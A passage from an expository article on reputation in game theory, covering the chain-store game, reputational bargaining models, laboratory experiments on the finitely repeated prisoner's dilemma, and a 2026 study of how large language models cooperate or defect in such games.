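This outcome is nearly unique. Kreps and Wilson found other sequential equilibria, including one in which even a strong store shares the market because the next competitor would take a fight as a sign of weakness. They rule out such beliefs by requiring that a fight never lower the store's reputation. As in the prisoner's dilemma, the same outcome can arise even when every competitor knows that the store is ordinary, as long as none is sure the others know it.

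Real firms might not find the exact frequencies with which the store and the competitors randomize near the end. Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler (2026), in *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games*, tested standard learning algorithms on simpler, one-shot games in which one player has a hidden type. The algorithms reliably reached equilibria in which each player had a single best choice, but mostly failed when the only equilibrium required randomizing. The early competitors' decision requires less precision, since with β = 0.5 they stay out as long as they think a fight is more likely than not.

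Milgrom and Roberts reach a similar result with committed types closer to those in the 1982 prisoner's dilemma model. In their model, fighting always costs the store money, but competitors suspect that the store may follow a simple rule, either always fighting or always sharing. They cite early twentieth-century government studies that found shipping lines using "fighting ships" to undercut new rivals. They acknowledge that it is hard to establish whether the lines meant to deter later entrants.

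### When the entrant may be tough too

Suppose the store faces a single competitor again and again, and that the competitor may also be committed. A committed competitor enters even if it expects a fight. An ordinary competitor can then imitate it, while an ordinary store keeps fighting, each hoping that the other will give up first. This is a war of attrition, in which each side takes losses to continue.

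Kreps and Wilson solve a version in which the firms can change course at any moment. With the payoffs above, the store loses 1 point per unit of time while fighting and gains 2*t* if the competitor gives up with *t* units left, so it is willing to keep fighting only if the competitor gives up at a rate of 1/(2*t*). The competitor loses 0.5 points per unit of time and gains 0.5*t* if the store gives up, so it is willing to keep fighting only if the store gives up at a rate of 1/*t*.

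Each firm's reputation for being committed grows while it keeps going. Both reputations must reach certainty at the same moment, because an ordinary firm would quit at once if it became sure that its opponent was committed. With these payoffs, this requires the competitor's initial reputation to be the square root of the store's, for example 10 percent for the competitor and 1 percent for the store.

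If the reputations start in this balance, the firms begin by fighting, and half of the fights last more than 37 percent of the available time. Each ordinary firm gains nothing on average. Without the doubt, the competitor would have earned 0.5 points per unit of time and the store at least 0, so the doubt hurts the competitor without helping the store.

When the reputations are out of balance, one side may surrender at the start. If both reputations are 1 percent, an ordinary competitor is at a disadvantage, and from the store's point of view there is a 90 percent chance that the competitor gives up immediately. The store wins most of these encounters without a fight because the competitor fears one.

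Such a war can happen only if both sides could benefit later from a reputation for toughness. If competitors play only once, ordinary ones have little reason to pretend to be tough.

### Bargaining with someone who may never give in

Bargaining over how to divide a surplus produces similar contests, even if neither side can attack the other. In a model that Roger Myerson published in 1991, two players take turns proposing how to split a dollar, and both lose from delay. One player may be committed to demanding a fixed share and accepting nothing less. Fanning and Wolitzky explain in *Reputational Bargaining* (2020) that when both players are patient, this player gets almost all of that share, however small the chance that the player is committed.

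An opponent who rejects the demand must expect the player to soften soon. Each time the player doesn't, the opponent becomes more convinced that the player is committed. If the players can make offers frequently, the opponent therefore accepts almost at once. So when the doubt concerns only one player, the bargain heavily favors that player and is reached with hardly any delay.

Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, allow either player to be committed to a demand. Suppose that player 1 demands a share α₁, player 2 demands α₂, and the demands add up to more than 1. If an ordinary player offers a compromise that a committed player would never make, the offer reveals that they are ordinary, and by Myerson's argument the other player then gets their full demand. When offers are frequent, an ordinary player can therefore effectively only hold out or concede, regardless of the order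 in which the players make offers.

Let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be the rates at which the players discount the future. If player 1 concedes, they receive 1 − α₂ immediately. Waiting costs them *r*₁(1 − α₂) per unit of time, the interest on that share. If player 2 concedes first, player 1 gains the difference between α₁ and 1 − α₂, which is α₁ + α₂ − 1. Player 1 is therefore indifferent when player 2 concedes at the rate

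λ₂ = *r*₁(1 − α₂)/(α₁ + α₂ − 1).

Player 1's rate, λ₁, has the same form with the players' labels swapped. Both rates must hold for as long as the contest continues, because if player 2 conceded faster, player 1 would strictly prefer to wait, and if player 2 conceded more slowly, player 1 would concede at once.

Suppose that both players demand 60 percent and discount the future by 1 percent a month. Each then concedes at a rate of 0.01 × 0.4/0.2, or 2 percent a month. They start with the same reputation, so neither has to give in at the start. An ordinary player is indifferent between conceding immediately and waiting, so their expected payoff is the 40 percent they would get by conceding immediately. Two such players together expect 80 percent of the surplus, and delay wastes the other 20 percent.

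| Each player's demand | Each ordinary player expects | Share that delay wastes | Half of the disputes last longer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 49% | 2% | 6 weeks |
| 55% | 45% | 10% | 8 months |
| 60% | 40% | 20% | 17 months |
| 80% | 20% | 60% | 8½ years |

The concession rates do not depend on the size of the doubt. If the doubt falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, the maximum time rises from 230 months to 345 before each player is certain that the other is committed, but each ordinary player still expects 40 percent. Almost none of the loss comes from negotiations that fail altogether, because with a 1 percent doubt both players are committed in only one negotiation in ten thousand.

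If one side starts with a better reputation, the other sometimes concedes immediately. Suppose both demand 60 percent of the surplus, and player 1 has a reputation of 2 percent and player 2 has one of 1 percent. Player 2 then gives in at the start half the time. If player 2 holds out instead, their reputation doubles to 2 percent and the contest continues on equal terms. Player 1 expects 50 percent of the surplus and player 2 still expects 40, so a tenth is wasted.

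Laboratory experiments support part of this account. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2023), in *Bargaining and reputation*, found that people imitated the obstinate types the experimenters had introduced. Fanning and Wolitzky add that many participants nevertheless asked for an equal split, and that delays were longer than the theory predicts.

### When the delay disappears

The constant loss of a fifth depends on exact symmetry. Abreu and Gul prove that if the players' concession rates differ, delay vanishes as both doubts shrink toward zero at the same rate. Tiny initial reputations take a long time to grow, so even a slightly faster growth rate gives one player a decisive lead. The other player has to make up for this by conceding at the start with a probability close to 1.

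Outcomes can approach this limit extremely slowly. Suppose that both players demand 60 percent, but one discounts the future by 1 percent a month and the other by 1.02 percent. With a doubt of 1 percent on each side, the less patient player concedes immediately about 9 percent of the time, and delay still wastes 18 percent of the surplus. With a doubt of one in a million, the chance of immediate concession rises to 24 percent. It reaches 90 percent only when the doubt falls to one in 10⁵¹. So for two closely matched parties, the symmetric case describes outcomes at any realistic level of doubt better than the limit does.

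The limit is more useful when players can choose among many demands. Abreu and Gul show that the delay then vanishes, and the players divide the surplus according to their patience, under the following conditions:

1. Both players' doubts shrink to zero at the same rate, with the relative likelihood of the various committed demands held fixed.
2. Each side's possible committed demands are closely spaced over the whole range from nothing to everything.
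3. The players can make offers very frequently, and this limit comes first, before the doubts become small.

If every possible share lies within one percentage point of some committed demand, the loss from delay is eventually at most four percentage points. Equally patient players each get close to half.

Moderate demands have an advantage because a player who asks for less must concede faster, and therefore builds a reputation faster. Suppose two players share the discount rate *r*, and one asks for 50 percent while the other asks for 60. The first concedes at rate 5*r* and the second at rate 4*r*. If both have initial reputations of 1 percent, the greedier player concedes immediately 60 percent of the time. If both have initial reputations of one in a million, this rises to 94 percent. An ordinary player therefore does better to imitate someone who insists on half than someone who insists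 on more.

The second condition matters most when the parties are symmetric. In a model by Compte and Jehiel that Abreu and Gul discuss, ordinary players imitate the least greedy type that demands more than half. If that type demands 55 percent, delay wastes a tenth of the surplus, however small the doubt.

Allowing a full range of demands does not always prevent delay either. Fanning and Wolitzky describe a 2018 model by Fanning in which the players know their costs of delay may change on a certain date, as when an election will decide which party can better afford a stalemate. Each side makes an aggressive demand and waits, hoping the date will bring bad news for the other. Compromises that would benefit both exist, but proposing one only makes waiting more attractive to the opponent. Delay often remains even as the doubts shrink to zero.

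### One reputation in several negotiations

A government may negotiate with several groups of creditors at once, and a firm with several unions. *Reputational Spillovers* (Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser, 2026) studies a central player who bargains with two others under a single reputation. Everyone sees every concession, so if the central player gives in to one opponent, it reveals to the other that it is not committed and has to give in to both.

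Suppose a firm is negotiating with two unions, A and B, over equally valuable contracts. All three parties demand 60 percent of a contract's value and are equally patient. The probability of being committed to that demand is 4 percent for A, 2 percent for the firm and 1 percent for B. In two separate, private negotiations, the firm would expect 40 percent of the value of the contract with A and 50 percent of the value of the contract with B, for a total of 0.9 times the value of one contract.

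When the negotiations are public, the firm can concede only on both contracts together. Waiting therefore delays a payoff worth 0.8 of a contract, instead of 0.4, while a concession by B still gains the firm only 0.2. So the firm is willing to wait only if B concedes at twice the usual rate. Union A, which has the strongest reputation, holds out during this phase.

Because B concedes twice as fast, its reputation grows twice as fast, rising from 1 to 4 percent in the time the firm's reputation takes to rise from 2 to 4 percent. B therefore no longer has to give in at the start, which it did half the time when negotiations were private, and the firm's expected total falls from 0.9 to 0.8. The firm no longer gives in to Union A at the start either, so A's share falls from 50 to about 44 percent, while B still expects 40 percent.

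B can gain if the firm's dispute with A is more important to the firm. If the reputations are the same but the contract with A is worth three times as much, B's reputation grows four times as fast as the firm's. To avoid falling behind, the firm must concede to both unions immediately with a probability of 29 percent. B then expects 46 percent of its contract instead of 40. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser suggest that small creditors who refuse to settle in a debt crisis may benefit in the same way.

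Public negotiations change the payoffs only if one of the outer players has the strongest reputation. If the firm's reputation were at least as strong as both unions', it would do just as well as in two private negotiations. But when the firm does lose, a smaller doubt does not reduce its loss. Dividing all three probabilities by a thousand would leave every payoff in the example unchanged. The model gives all three players the same fixed demand and the same patience, as in the symmetric case where delay persists between two players. It therefore leaves open whether a wider choice of demands would remove the loss.

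### What decides whether imitation helps or harms

Kreps and Wilson suspected that a theorist could obtain almost any outcome by choosing the initial doubt cleverly enough, and Fudenberg and Maskin later proved a general result of this kind. A committed type influences ordinary players only if being mistaken for it is profitable. If competitors suspected the chain store only of always sharing, nothing would change, because an ordinary store already shares. In the prisoner's dilemma, suspecting the other player of always defecting also changes nothing. An opponent's best reply to tit-for-tat benefits both players, but a competitor's best reply to a store that always fights is to leave the market to that store.

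The types that survive in a population may be less hostile than those a theorist would pick. Fanning and Wolitzky describe an evolutionary model by Abreu and Sethi in which stubborn bargainers persist because rational players incur a payoff penalty for their sophistication. Whenever a type that demands 60 percent survives, so does one that demands 40 percent, and the two agree immediately. Embrey and colleagues report such accommodating players in their experiment too.

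The outcome also depends on whether both players' imitations can succeed at once. Two players who imitate tit-for-tat cooperate from the first round, but if both imitate someone who insists on 60 percent, they cannot both get it and have to find out who will give in. In *Lecture 12*, Wolitzky (2024) similarly contrasts the theory of repeated games, which studies how players can increase their joint surplus, with bargaining theory, which studies how they divide it and how much they waste trying to get a larger share.

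Many real relationships involve both problems. Fanning and Wolitzky summarize a model by Abreu and Pearce in which players repeatedly choose how to treat each other while negotiating a binding contract about their future conduct. As the probability that a player is committed approaches zero, the players reach an efficient agreement, but each one's share depends on how much harm they can threaten before they agree. This result requires committed players to announce their future behavior truthfully at the start.

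Imitation often harms people who never take part in a fight. In the 100-market example, the 94 competitors that stay out each give up the half point they would have earned from an ordinary store that shared. Those markets have no price wars, so a count of price wars would miss this loss. Milgrom and Roberts similarly note that in their model, the threat can continue to deter entry even as the initial doubt and the chance of a price war both approach zero.

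In bargaining, delay hurts both sides, and the side that can bear it more easily gets better terms. Abreu and Gul show that a player who is vastly more patient than the other can get almost as much as the greediest type they might imitate would demand, provided the opponent is ordinary.

A good alternative to agreement can remove the incentive to appear stubborn. Suppose two equally patient players might each be committed to demanding 60 percent, but either can leave at any time and get 45 percent elsewhere. An ordinary player who became convinced that the other was committed would leave instead of accepting 40 percent. Compte and Jehiel proved that pretending to be committed is then pointless, so ordinary players reveal themselves and split the surplus about equally without delay. When Heggedal and colleagues tested this in the laboratory, participants did imitate stubborn bargainers less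 often. But according to Fanning and Wolitzky, participants also walked away too often, and bargaining was no more efficient than it was without the outside alternative.

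## Whether reputation explains cooperation in human experiments

People who play the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma in a laboratory usually cooperate for much of the game and defect near the end. The 1982 theorem of Kreps and colleagues predicts this pattern, but so do several rival explanations. According to the theorem, selfish players imitate a tit-for-tat player because their opponents think they might be one. But many players may really be conditional cooperators, who like to cooperate with anyone who does the same. Players may also take many games to learn that they earn more by defecting before the other player does. Or they may think about the last round only when it is close.

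A single game rarely shows which explanation is right, so experimenters have looked at how play changes over many games. They have also varied what players believe about their opponents, how long they play and what they can earn.

### Players learn to cooperate before they learn to defect at the end

In *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames*, Selten and Stoecker (1986) had 35 economics and business students play 25 games of ten rounds each, changing opponents after every game. In the first five games, 18 percent of pairs cooperated for at least the first four rounds and then stopped for good once somebody defected. That share rose to 96 percent in the last five games.

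Under the reputation theory, rational players would show this mature pattern in their first game. But the students had to discover that cooperation was possible, and only later that defecting near the end earned them more. Selten and Stoecker therefore reject the theory as a description of how people behave.

The students also planned to defect earlier as they gained experience. The average round in which they planned to start fell from 9.2 in the thirteenth game to 7.4 in the last. These figures are partly guesswork, because a player whose opponent defects first never reveals their own plan. In about a third of cases, Selten and Stoecker therefore relied on the students' written comments or estimated the plan from their stated expectations. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, add that the set of students behind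 each average changed from game to game, which may account for some of the decline.

The reputation theory could explain the earlier defections if players started out expecting many tit-for-tat players and lowered their estimate as they met few of them. With the payoffs of the running example, cooperation would end two rounds earlier each time the estimate fell to a third of its previous value. But this does not explain why so few pairs cooperated in the first games, when the estimate would have been highest.

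Selten and Stoecker propose a simple learning rule instead. A player whose opponent defected first, or in the same round, may plan to defect one round earlier in the next game. A player who defected first may plan to wait one round longer, since the opponent might have continued to cooperate. Only 21 of 585 decisions to change or keep a plan went against the rule. Selten and Stoecker also estimated each student's tendencies from the first 20 games and used them to predict, with some success, who would shift most in the last five.

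Another experiment, published by Bereby-Meyer and Roth in 2006, also points to learning. According to Embrey and colleagues, Bereby-Meyer and Roth made some players' payoffs vary at random while keeping the averages the same. The random variation slowed both the rise of cooperation in early rounds and its decline in late ones, although it should not change the behavior of players who simply maximize their expected payoff.

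Other experiments seemed to contradict Selten and Stoecker. In Andreoni and Miller (1993), *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, players who kept the same partner throughout each ten-round game seemed to become more cooperative with experience. On average, these 14 players first saw a defection in round 1.5 of their first game, but in round 5.5 of their twentieth.

Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, resolved this conflict by reanalyzing the original data from five experiments, with 340 participants, and running new sessions. They found that beginners often switch between cooperation and defection. With practice, most settle on what the paper calls a threshold strategy. They cooperate until a chosen round or until the other player defects, whichever comes first, and then defect to the end. In the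 pooled data, 52 percent of play fitted such a strategy in the first game and 79 percent in the last.

As players learn to follow a threshold strategy, they stop making many of their early defections, so the average round of first defection can rise even while they choose earlier thresholds. In the most cooperative of the new sessions, this average was 5.3 in both halves. But among pairs who had cooperated in round 1, the first defection came earlier with experience. The most common round for cooperation to break down became about one round earlier for every ten games played.

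### Changing what players believe about their opponents

Andreoni and Miller tested the reputation theory by giving players different reasons to suspect that they faced a tit-for-tat player. Everybody made 200 choices, under one of four conditions:

- **Partners** played 20 games of ten rounds, with a new partner for each game.
- **Strangers** changed opponents after every round, so they could not build a reputation.
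- Players in a third group played ten-round games in which they had a 50 percent chance of facing a computer that played tit-for-tat.
- In a fourth group, that chance was only 0.1 percent.

Embrey and colleagues report that cooperation was highest with the 50 percent chance and lowest among strangers. The other two conditions fell in between and did not differ significantly from each other. By the end, more than 60 percent of players in each of the three repeated conditions cooperated in round 1, but fewer than 10 percent did in round 10.

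Andreoni and Miller consider this strong support for the reputation theory. It shows that players cooperate more when they have reason to expect tit-for-tat. But a player with a 50 percent chance of meeting a tit-for-tat computer should cooperate simply because the computer will probably reward it, without trying to deceive anybody. The 0.1 percent condition could have tested whether a tiny doubt is enough, but ordinary partners cooperated about as much without any mention of a computer. They presumably already had a larger doubt, and adding 0.1 percent to it made no visible difference.

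That doubt had some basis, since Andreoni and Miller found that strangers kept cooperating at a steady rate even after 200 rounds, though the rate was below 30 percent in the last ten. They conclude that reputations for cooperation are "well-deserved", because a significant number of people really are inclined to cooperate.

If reputation explains cooperation in these experiments, selfish players should cooperate in early rounds much more reliably than they do. In a 1996 experiment by Cooper and colleagues, whose data Embrey and colleagues include, 30 people played two ten-round games. In the last round, where a selfish player always defects, 20 percent cooperated in the first game and 27 percent in the second. Suppose one player in five was a conditional cooperator and all the others defected from the start. A selfish player who cooperated until the other defected, and otherwise defected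 only in round 10, would have averaged about 1.5 points per game, where 1 point is the payoff for one round of mutual cooperation. Always defecting would have averaged about 0.3 points. Yet at least a third of the participants defected in round 1. Either much of the last-round cooperation was a mistake, or many players did not make the calculation the theory attributes to them.

A more direct test is to remove the doubt. In a 2015 experiment by Cox, Jones, Pflum and Healy, which Embrey and colleagues also describe, 264 students played ten-round games in which one player moved first in each round and the other replied. Everybody played five games, then five more against new opponents. In one condition, first movers in the last five games could see how their opponent had played in the first five. Players didn't know this beforehand, so they had no reason to hide how they were inclined to play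 in the first five games.

With the payoffs in this experiment, the theory works as it does in the chain-store game. A first mover should cooperate in the last round if the chance of facing a tit-for-tat player is at least 4/7. Each additional round multiplies the required chance by 4/7, so 0.4 percent is enough in a ten-round game. But a second mover who has ever exploited a cooperating opponent cannot be a tit-for-tat player, so the chance falls to zero and both players should defect throughout. Kreps and colleagues showed that cooperation can survive if each player knows the other is rational but this is not common knowledge, which hardly applies here because both players knew that the histories were visible.

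Cooperation rose slightly instead of collapsing. Of the first movers who had usually defected in round 1 of the earlier games, 73 percent switched to usually cooperating in round 1 when they could see their opponents' histories, compared with 32 percent when they could not. Only about a quarter of the second movers whose histories marked them as selfish went on to play mainly as defectors. But first movers who had been trusting cooperated for fewer rounds when they saw that an opponent had usually defected.

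This is strong evidence against the version of the theory in which players hope to be mistaken for tit-for-tat players, but it does not rule out every version. A player who has always cooperated until round 9 and then defected might be committed to that strategy, but assuming this would again mean choosing the committed type to fit the outcome.

Cox and colleagues suggest that players roughly guess how long the other player will cooperate, without asking whether a rational opponent would behave that way. With the payoffs of the running example, a player who waits one more round instead of defecting now loses half a point if the other player starts to defect in this round or the next, and gains 1 point if the other cooperates for longer. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if the chance of longer cooperation is at least one third. Someone who thinks the opponent is equally likely to start defecting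 in any of ten rounds, or never, should cooperate for at least eight rounds, even if there are no tit-for-tat types and neither player is trying to build a reputation.

### How payoffs and the length of the game matter

People usually cooperate more in longer games. One common explanation is limited foresight, since a longer game requires more steps of backward induction. But a longer game also makes cooperation more valuable, because a player who trusts the wrong person is still exploited for only one round, while successful cooperation brings gains over more rounds.

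To separate the two effects, Embrey and colleagues calculate how confident a player must be for cooperation to be worth trying. The bet is the one in Rasmusen's example, on an opponent who either uses grim trigger, here with probability *p*, or always defects, except that the player does not plan to defect in the last round. In a game of *H* rounds, it breaks even with always defecting when

*p* = −*b*/(*H* − *a* − *b*).

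In the running example this is about 6 percent for ten rounds. Embrey and colleagues ran games of four and eight rounds with two sets of payoffs, one harsh (*a* = 4, *b* = −2.83) and one mild (*a* = 2, *b* = −1.42). With these payoffs, the necessary confidence was the same in the eight-round game with harsh payoffs as in the four-round game with mild ones. Students at New York University each played up to 30 games under one of the four conditions.

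| Payoffs and length | Necessary confidence | Cooperation in round 1, games 1–15 | Cooperation in round 1, games 16–30 | Cooperation in the last round, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh, 4 rounds | 100% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Harsh, 8 rounds | 41% | 49% | 57% | 4% |
| Mild, 4 rounds | 41% | 49% | 45% | 4% |
| Mild, 8 rounds | 19% | 80% | 88% | 3% |

Cooperation rates in round 1 did not differ significantly between the eight-round harsh game and the four-round mild one. If the number of reasoning steps mattered in itself, people should have cooperated more in the eight-round game. The result therefore counts against limited foresight as the reason people cooperate more in longer games, if the formula captures the effect of the payoffs correctly. It does not distinguish imitation from rough guesses about the opponent, since both make cooperation depend on the chance that the other player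 will return it.

Payoffs also determine how fast cooperation unravels. Under the mild payoffs, waiting one more round to defect is worthwhile if the chance that the opponent will keep cooperating beyond the next round is somewhat more than half. Under the harsh payoffs, that chance must be about three quarters, so a few early defectors are enough to make waiting unprofitable.

Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each student and simulated up to 1,000 games. In the eight-round mild game, cooperation in round 1 stayed above 80 percent but was still slowly declining. In the other three conditions it soon fell below 10 percent. When the simulated students from the mild game played with the harsh payoffs, their cooperation fell below 10 percent in fewer than 50 games. The difference in speed therefore came mainly from the payoffs, not from differences between the participants.

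The simulations also suggest why players in the mild game learned so slowly. Many cooperated for longer than was best for them, but lost little by doing so. Embrey and colleagues see this as support for Radner's theory, in which players accept any strategy that earns them almost as much as the best response. They cite an experiment by Friedman and Oprea (2012) in which cooperation rose dramatically when players could react to each other at any moment instead of in eight separate rounds. A player gains very little by defecting first if the other can respond almost at once.

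### Players who really do prefer to cooperate

Thirty games may be too few to show where unraveling ends. In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mao, Dworkin and colleagues, 2017), 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games online over 20 consecutive weekdays. For several days the first defection came earlier and earlier in the game, as in shorter experiments, but this shift leveled off after about a week.

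About 40 percent of the players were what Mao and colleagues call resilient cooperators. They did not defect first, even when this cost them significantly. A learning model fitted to the data predicts that a large enough minority of such players can permanently stop the unraveling of cooperation among a rational majority.

In the running example, a selfish player does better by waiting to defect if the chance that the opponent will cooperate longer exceeds one third. If 40 percent of opponents never defect first, the chance is high enough even if all the others are about to defect, so selfish players have no reason to defect before the last round. With the mild payoffs of Embrey and colleagues, the chance must exceed one half, so 40 percent would not be enough by itself.

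As in the 1982 theorem, selfish players in such a population cooperate because the other player might be committed to cooperation. But in this experiment their doubt was large and justified, because many players were committed cooperators. Embrey and colleagues found a weaker effect in their own simulations, where removing the most cooperative students sped up the unraveling only to a limited extent.

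Conditional cooperators might be slow to learn, or might have different preferences. Chakraborty (2023), in *Motives Behind Cooperation in Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tried to distinguish these explanations by making the payoffs shrink from round to round. Ninety students at the University of British Columbia each played eight games of five rounds. For some students, each round was worth three quarters as much as the one before, and for others, one quarter as much.

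With the faster decline, selfish players have no reason to cooperate, whatever they believe about their opponents. Mutual cooperation in round 1 earns 1 point more than mutual defection, and a player whose opponent cooperates in that round gains 0.75 points by defecting instead of cooperating. Exploiting an opponent who cooperated in every later round would gain at most 0.58 points in total, so a selfish player can see that defecting is best without using backward induction.

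| | Slow decline | Fast decline |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in round 1 | 41% | 27% |
| Cooperation in round 5 | 12% | 23% |

Players cooperated less at the start when the payoffs declined quickly, as the reputation theory predicts. But they cooperated more at the end, and the same pattern appeared in further sessions with 132 other students. Reputation cannot explain the extra cooperation at the end because it is of no use in the last round. Limited foresight cannot explain it either, since even a short-sighted player can see that no round follows. The small stakes did not make the students choose carelessly, since 93 percent of those who had reached mutual cooperation in round 4 of the fast-decline games cooperated again in round 5.

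Chakraborty estimates that 40 to 49 percent of the students were selfish and that 36 to 45 percent were "efficiency-seeking", meaning they got extra satisfaction when both players cooperated. Another 6 to 20 percent cared about the other player's payoff, and at most 4 percent felt a duty to cooperate regardless of what the other player did. The efficiency-seekers resemble the players in Kreps and colleagues' second model, who enjoy cooperating with a cooperator.

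However, the estimated enjoyment is worth only about half of what a player gains by defecting on a cooperator in round 1. By round 5 of the fast-decline games, that gain had shrunk to less than one Canadian cent, so the enjoyment easily outweighed it. In an ordinary game, where the stakes stay the same, these players would still defect in the last round. They therefore could not be the cooperative type in the second model, who prefers cooperation even at full stakes. Their preferences can still slow the unraveling, because they lose more than selfish players if cooperation ends early.

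### What players expect and why they defect

Researchers in most of these experiments inferred players' motives from their moves. Kagel and McGee (2016) had teams of two discuss each decision in writing and recorded the discussions. Embrey and colleagues recount that the teams tried to guess when their opponents would defect and planned to defect one round earlier, without considering that their opponents might be doing the same. Kagel and McGee found no sign in the discussions that teams wanted to appear irrational. This is the most direct evidence against players deliberately imitating an irrational type, though people who discuss a plan with a teammate may reason differently from people who decide alone.

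The teams' reasoning resembles a single step of backward induction per game. If most opponents start to defect in round 9, a player learns to defect in round 8, and after more games others learn to defect in round 7. That would produce the slow shift toward earlier defection that Selten and Stoecker found, and would explain why the shift can stall when enough opponents never defect first.

In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked participants to predict the other player's moves and found the predictions generally accurate. Participants also expected behavior to develop differently in games with a known last round than in games without one. But their beliefs about the other player's strategy varied considerably from person to person. Sequential equilibrium in the 1982 model requires accurate beliefs, which these participants roughly had. It also assumes that all players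 start with the same estimate of how likely a committed type is, and these participants did not.

Selfish calculation still accounts for much of the cooperation. Partners cooperate more than strangers, and cooperation usually falls sharply in the last round. Embrey and colleagues cite two experiments, by Reuben and Suetens (2012) and by Cabral and colleagues (2014), designed to separate strategic cooperation from a wish to return kindness. In both, strategic motives dominated. A strategic player might want to influence what the opponent believes, as in the reputation theory, or might only expect the opponent to return cooperation for a few more rounds. Both motives often lead to the same moves, so evidence that cooperation is strategic does not by itself confirm the theory.

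People build reputations deliberately when others can see their record and choose whom to play with. In *Play it Again*, Kamei and Putterman (2016) had participants play a series of finitely repeated dilemma games and let them choose partners. When cooperation was valuable enough and players had good information about each other's past, they invested more in a cooperative reputation each time the game restarted. Even so, they began to defect earlier at the end of each game. A good record helped them find partners for later games. The 1982 model has no such reward because the relationship ends with the last round.

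## How language models play games with a known last round

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can play the repeated prisoner's dilemma in writing. An experimenter describes the payoffs, lists the earlier moves and asks the model for its next move. Many models write out their reasoning before they choose. A game costs a few cents, so researchers can run tens of thousands.

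*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, April 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, most of which lasted ten rounds. Each prompt stated the length of the game and the current round number, and listed all earlier moves. Letters such as J and F stood for the two options, so that the words "cooperate" and "defect" would not influence the models' choices.

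Sixteen mostly smaller models played against each other, against copies of themselves and against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, five times in each combination. Nine larger models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, played only against the fixed strategies, facing each one once per game.

Cooperation ranged from 1.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. These figures pool ten games, although Affonso sometimes labels them as prisoner's dilemma rates. Four of the games are versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three are public goods games, in which each player can contribute to a shared pot, and three are related dilemmas, such as a group of diners splitting a bill. The models differed much less in games of coordination and competition, and a model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size or generation did.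 The gap in cooperation therefore probably comes more from how developers trained the models than from how well the models handle strategy.

### Three ways of ending the game

The table gives the percentage of games in which selected models cooperated in a given round.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 71 | 56 | 57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 69 | 59 | 59 |
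| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 69 | 65 | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 67 | 61 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87 | 67 | 54 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63 | 45 | 30 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90 | 66 | 47 | 1 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 still cooperated in more than half of final rounds, while Affonso puts the usual human rate at 10 to 20 percent. The models' figures understate how consistently they returned cooperation, because some opponents defected regardless of what the models did. Only about eight of the 13 fixed strategies in the prisoner's dilemma keep cooperating with a partner who never defects first, so a player using tit-for-tat through the last round would have cooperated in about two thirds of final rounds. Cooperation by Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did not drop in the last round. Affonso describes this as a pattern of Anthropic's leading models, but Claude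 Sonnet 4.5 cooperated only about half as often in round 10 as in round 9.

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54 percent of ninth rounds but never in the tenth and last round, which it played 61 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro's cooperation also dropped to zero in the last round. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 cooperated in one of 68 last rounds, so the pattern is not limited to Google's models.

GPT-5 Nano defected almost every time from the first round on. Google's older Gemini 2.0 Flash was nearly as uncooperative, and its cooperation rate never exceeded 19 percent.

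The Claude models' written reasoning mentions fairness and mutual benefit even in round 10. Affonso suggests that the models may value cooperation for its own sake, but cautions that they may just not be inclined to apply backward induction. The experiment cannot show which explanation is correct, or whether the models are unwilling or unable to apply backward induction.

Defecting in round 10 doesn't require backward induction, however. A player only has to see that no round follows and that defection earns more points. Affonso's sample prompt gives the payoffs without telling the model to maximize its own points, so a model could understand the last round and still prefer the outcome that is good for both players. The prediction of zero cooperation is also too strong for one of the pooled games, because players who take too much from a shared resource destroy it for everyone, so some restraint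 is in each player's own interest.

Affonso also measured how the models responded to the opponent's previous move. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 percent of the time after cooperation and 4.5 percent of the time after defection, compared with 78 and 2.8 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Affonso likens Opus to tit-for-tat and Gemini to grim trigger because Gemini forgave less often, but Opus cooperated after only 8 of 179 defections and Gemini after 5 of 181. Neither strategy cooperates right after a defection, so distinguishing them requires seeing what a model does once a defector returns to cooperation.

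Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B fits no familiar strategy. It cooperated slightly more often after its opponent defected (22 percent of the time) than after its opponent cooperated (14 percent).

### Changes between model generations

Comparisons between generations are fairest among the sixteen models that faced the same opponents. Among OpenAI's Mini models, cooperation fell from 50 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 39 percent for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6 percent for GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8 percent for Gemini 2.0 to 29 percent for Gemini 2.5 and 57 percent for Gemini 3.

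GPT-4o Mini defected 50 percent of the time and GPT-5 Mini 94 percent, a large change for anyone who relied on the earlier behavior. Affonso warns that a company replacing the first model with the second would get one that defects 33 times as often, but 33 is the factor by which cooperation fell between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano.

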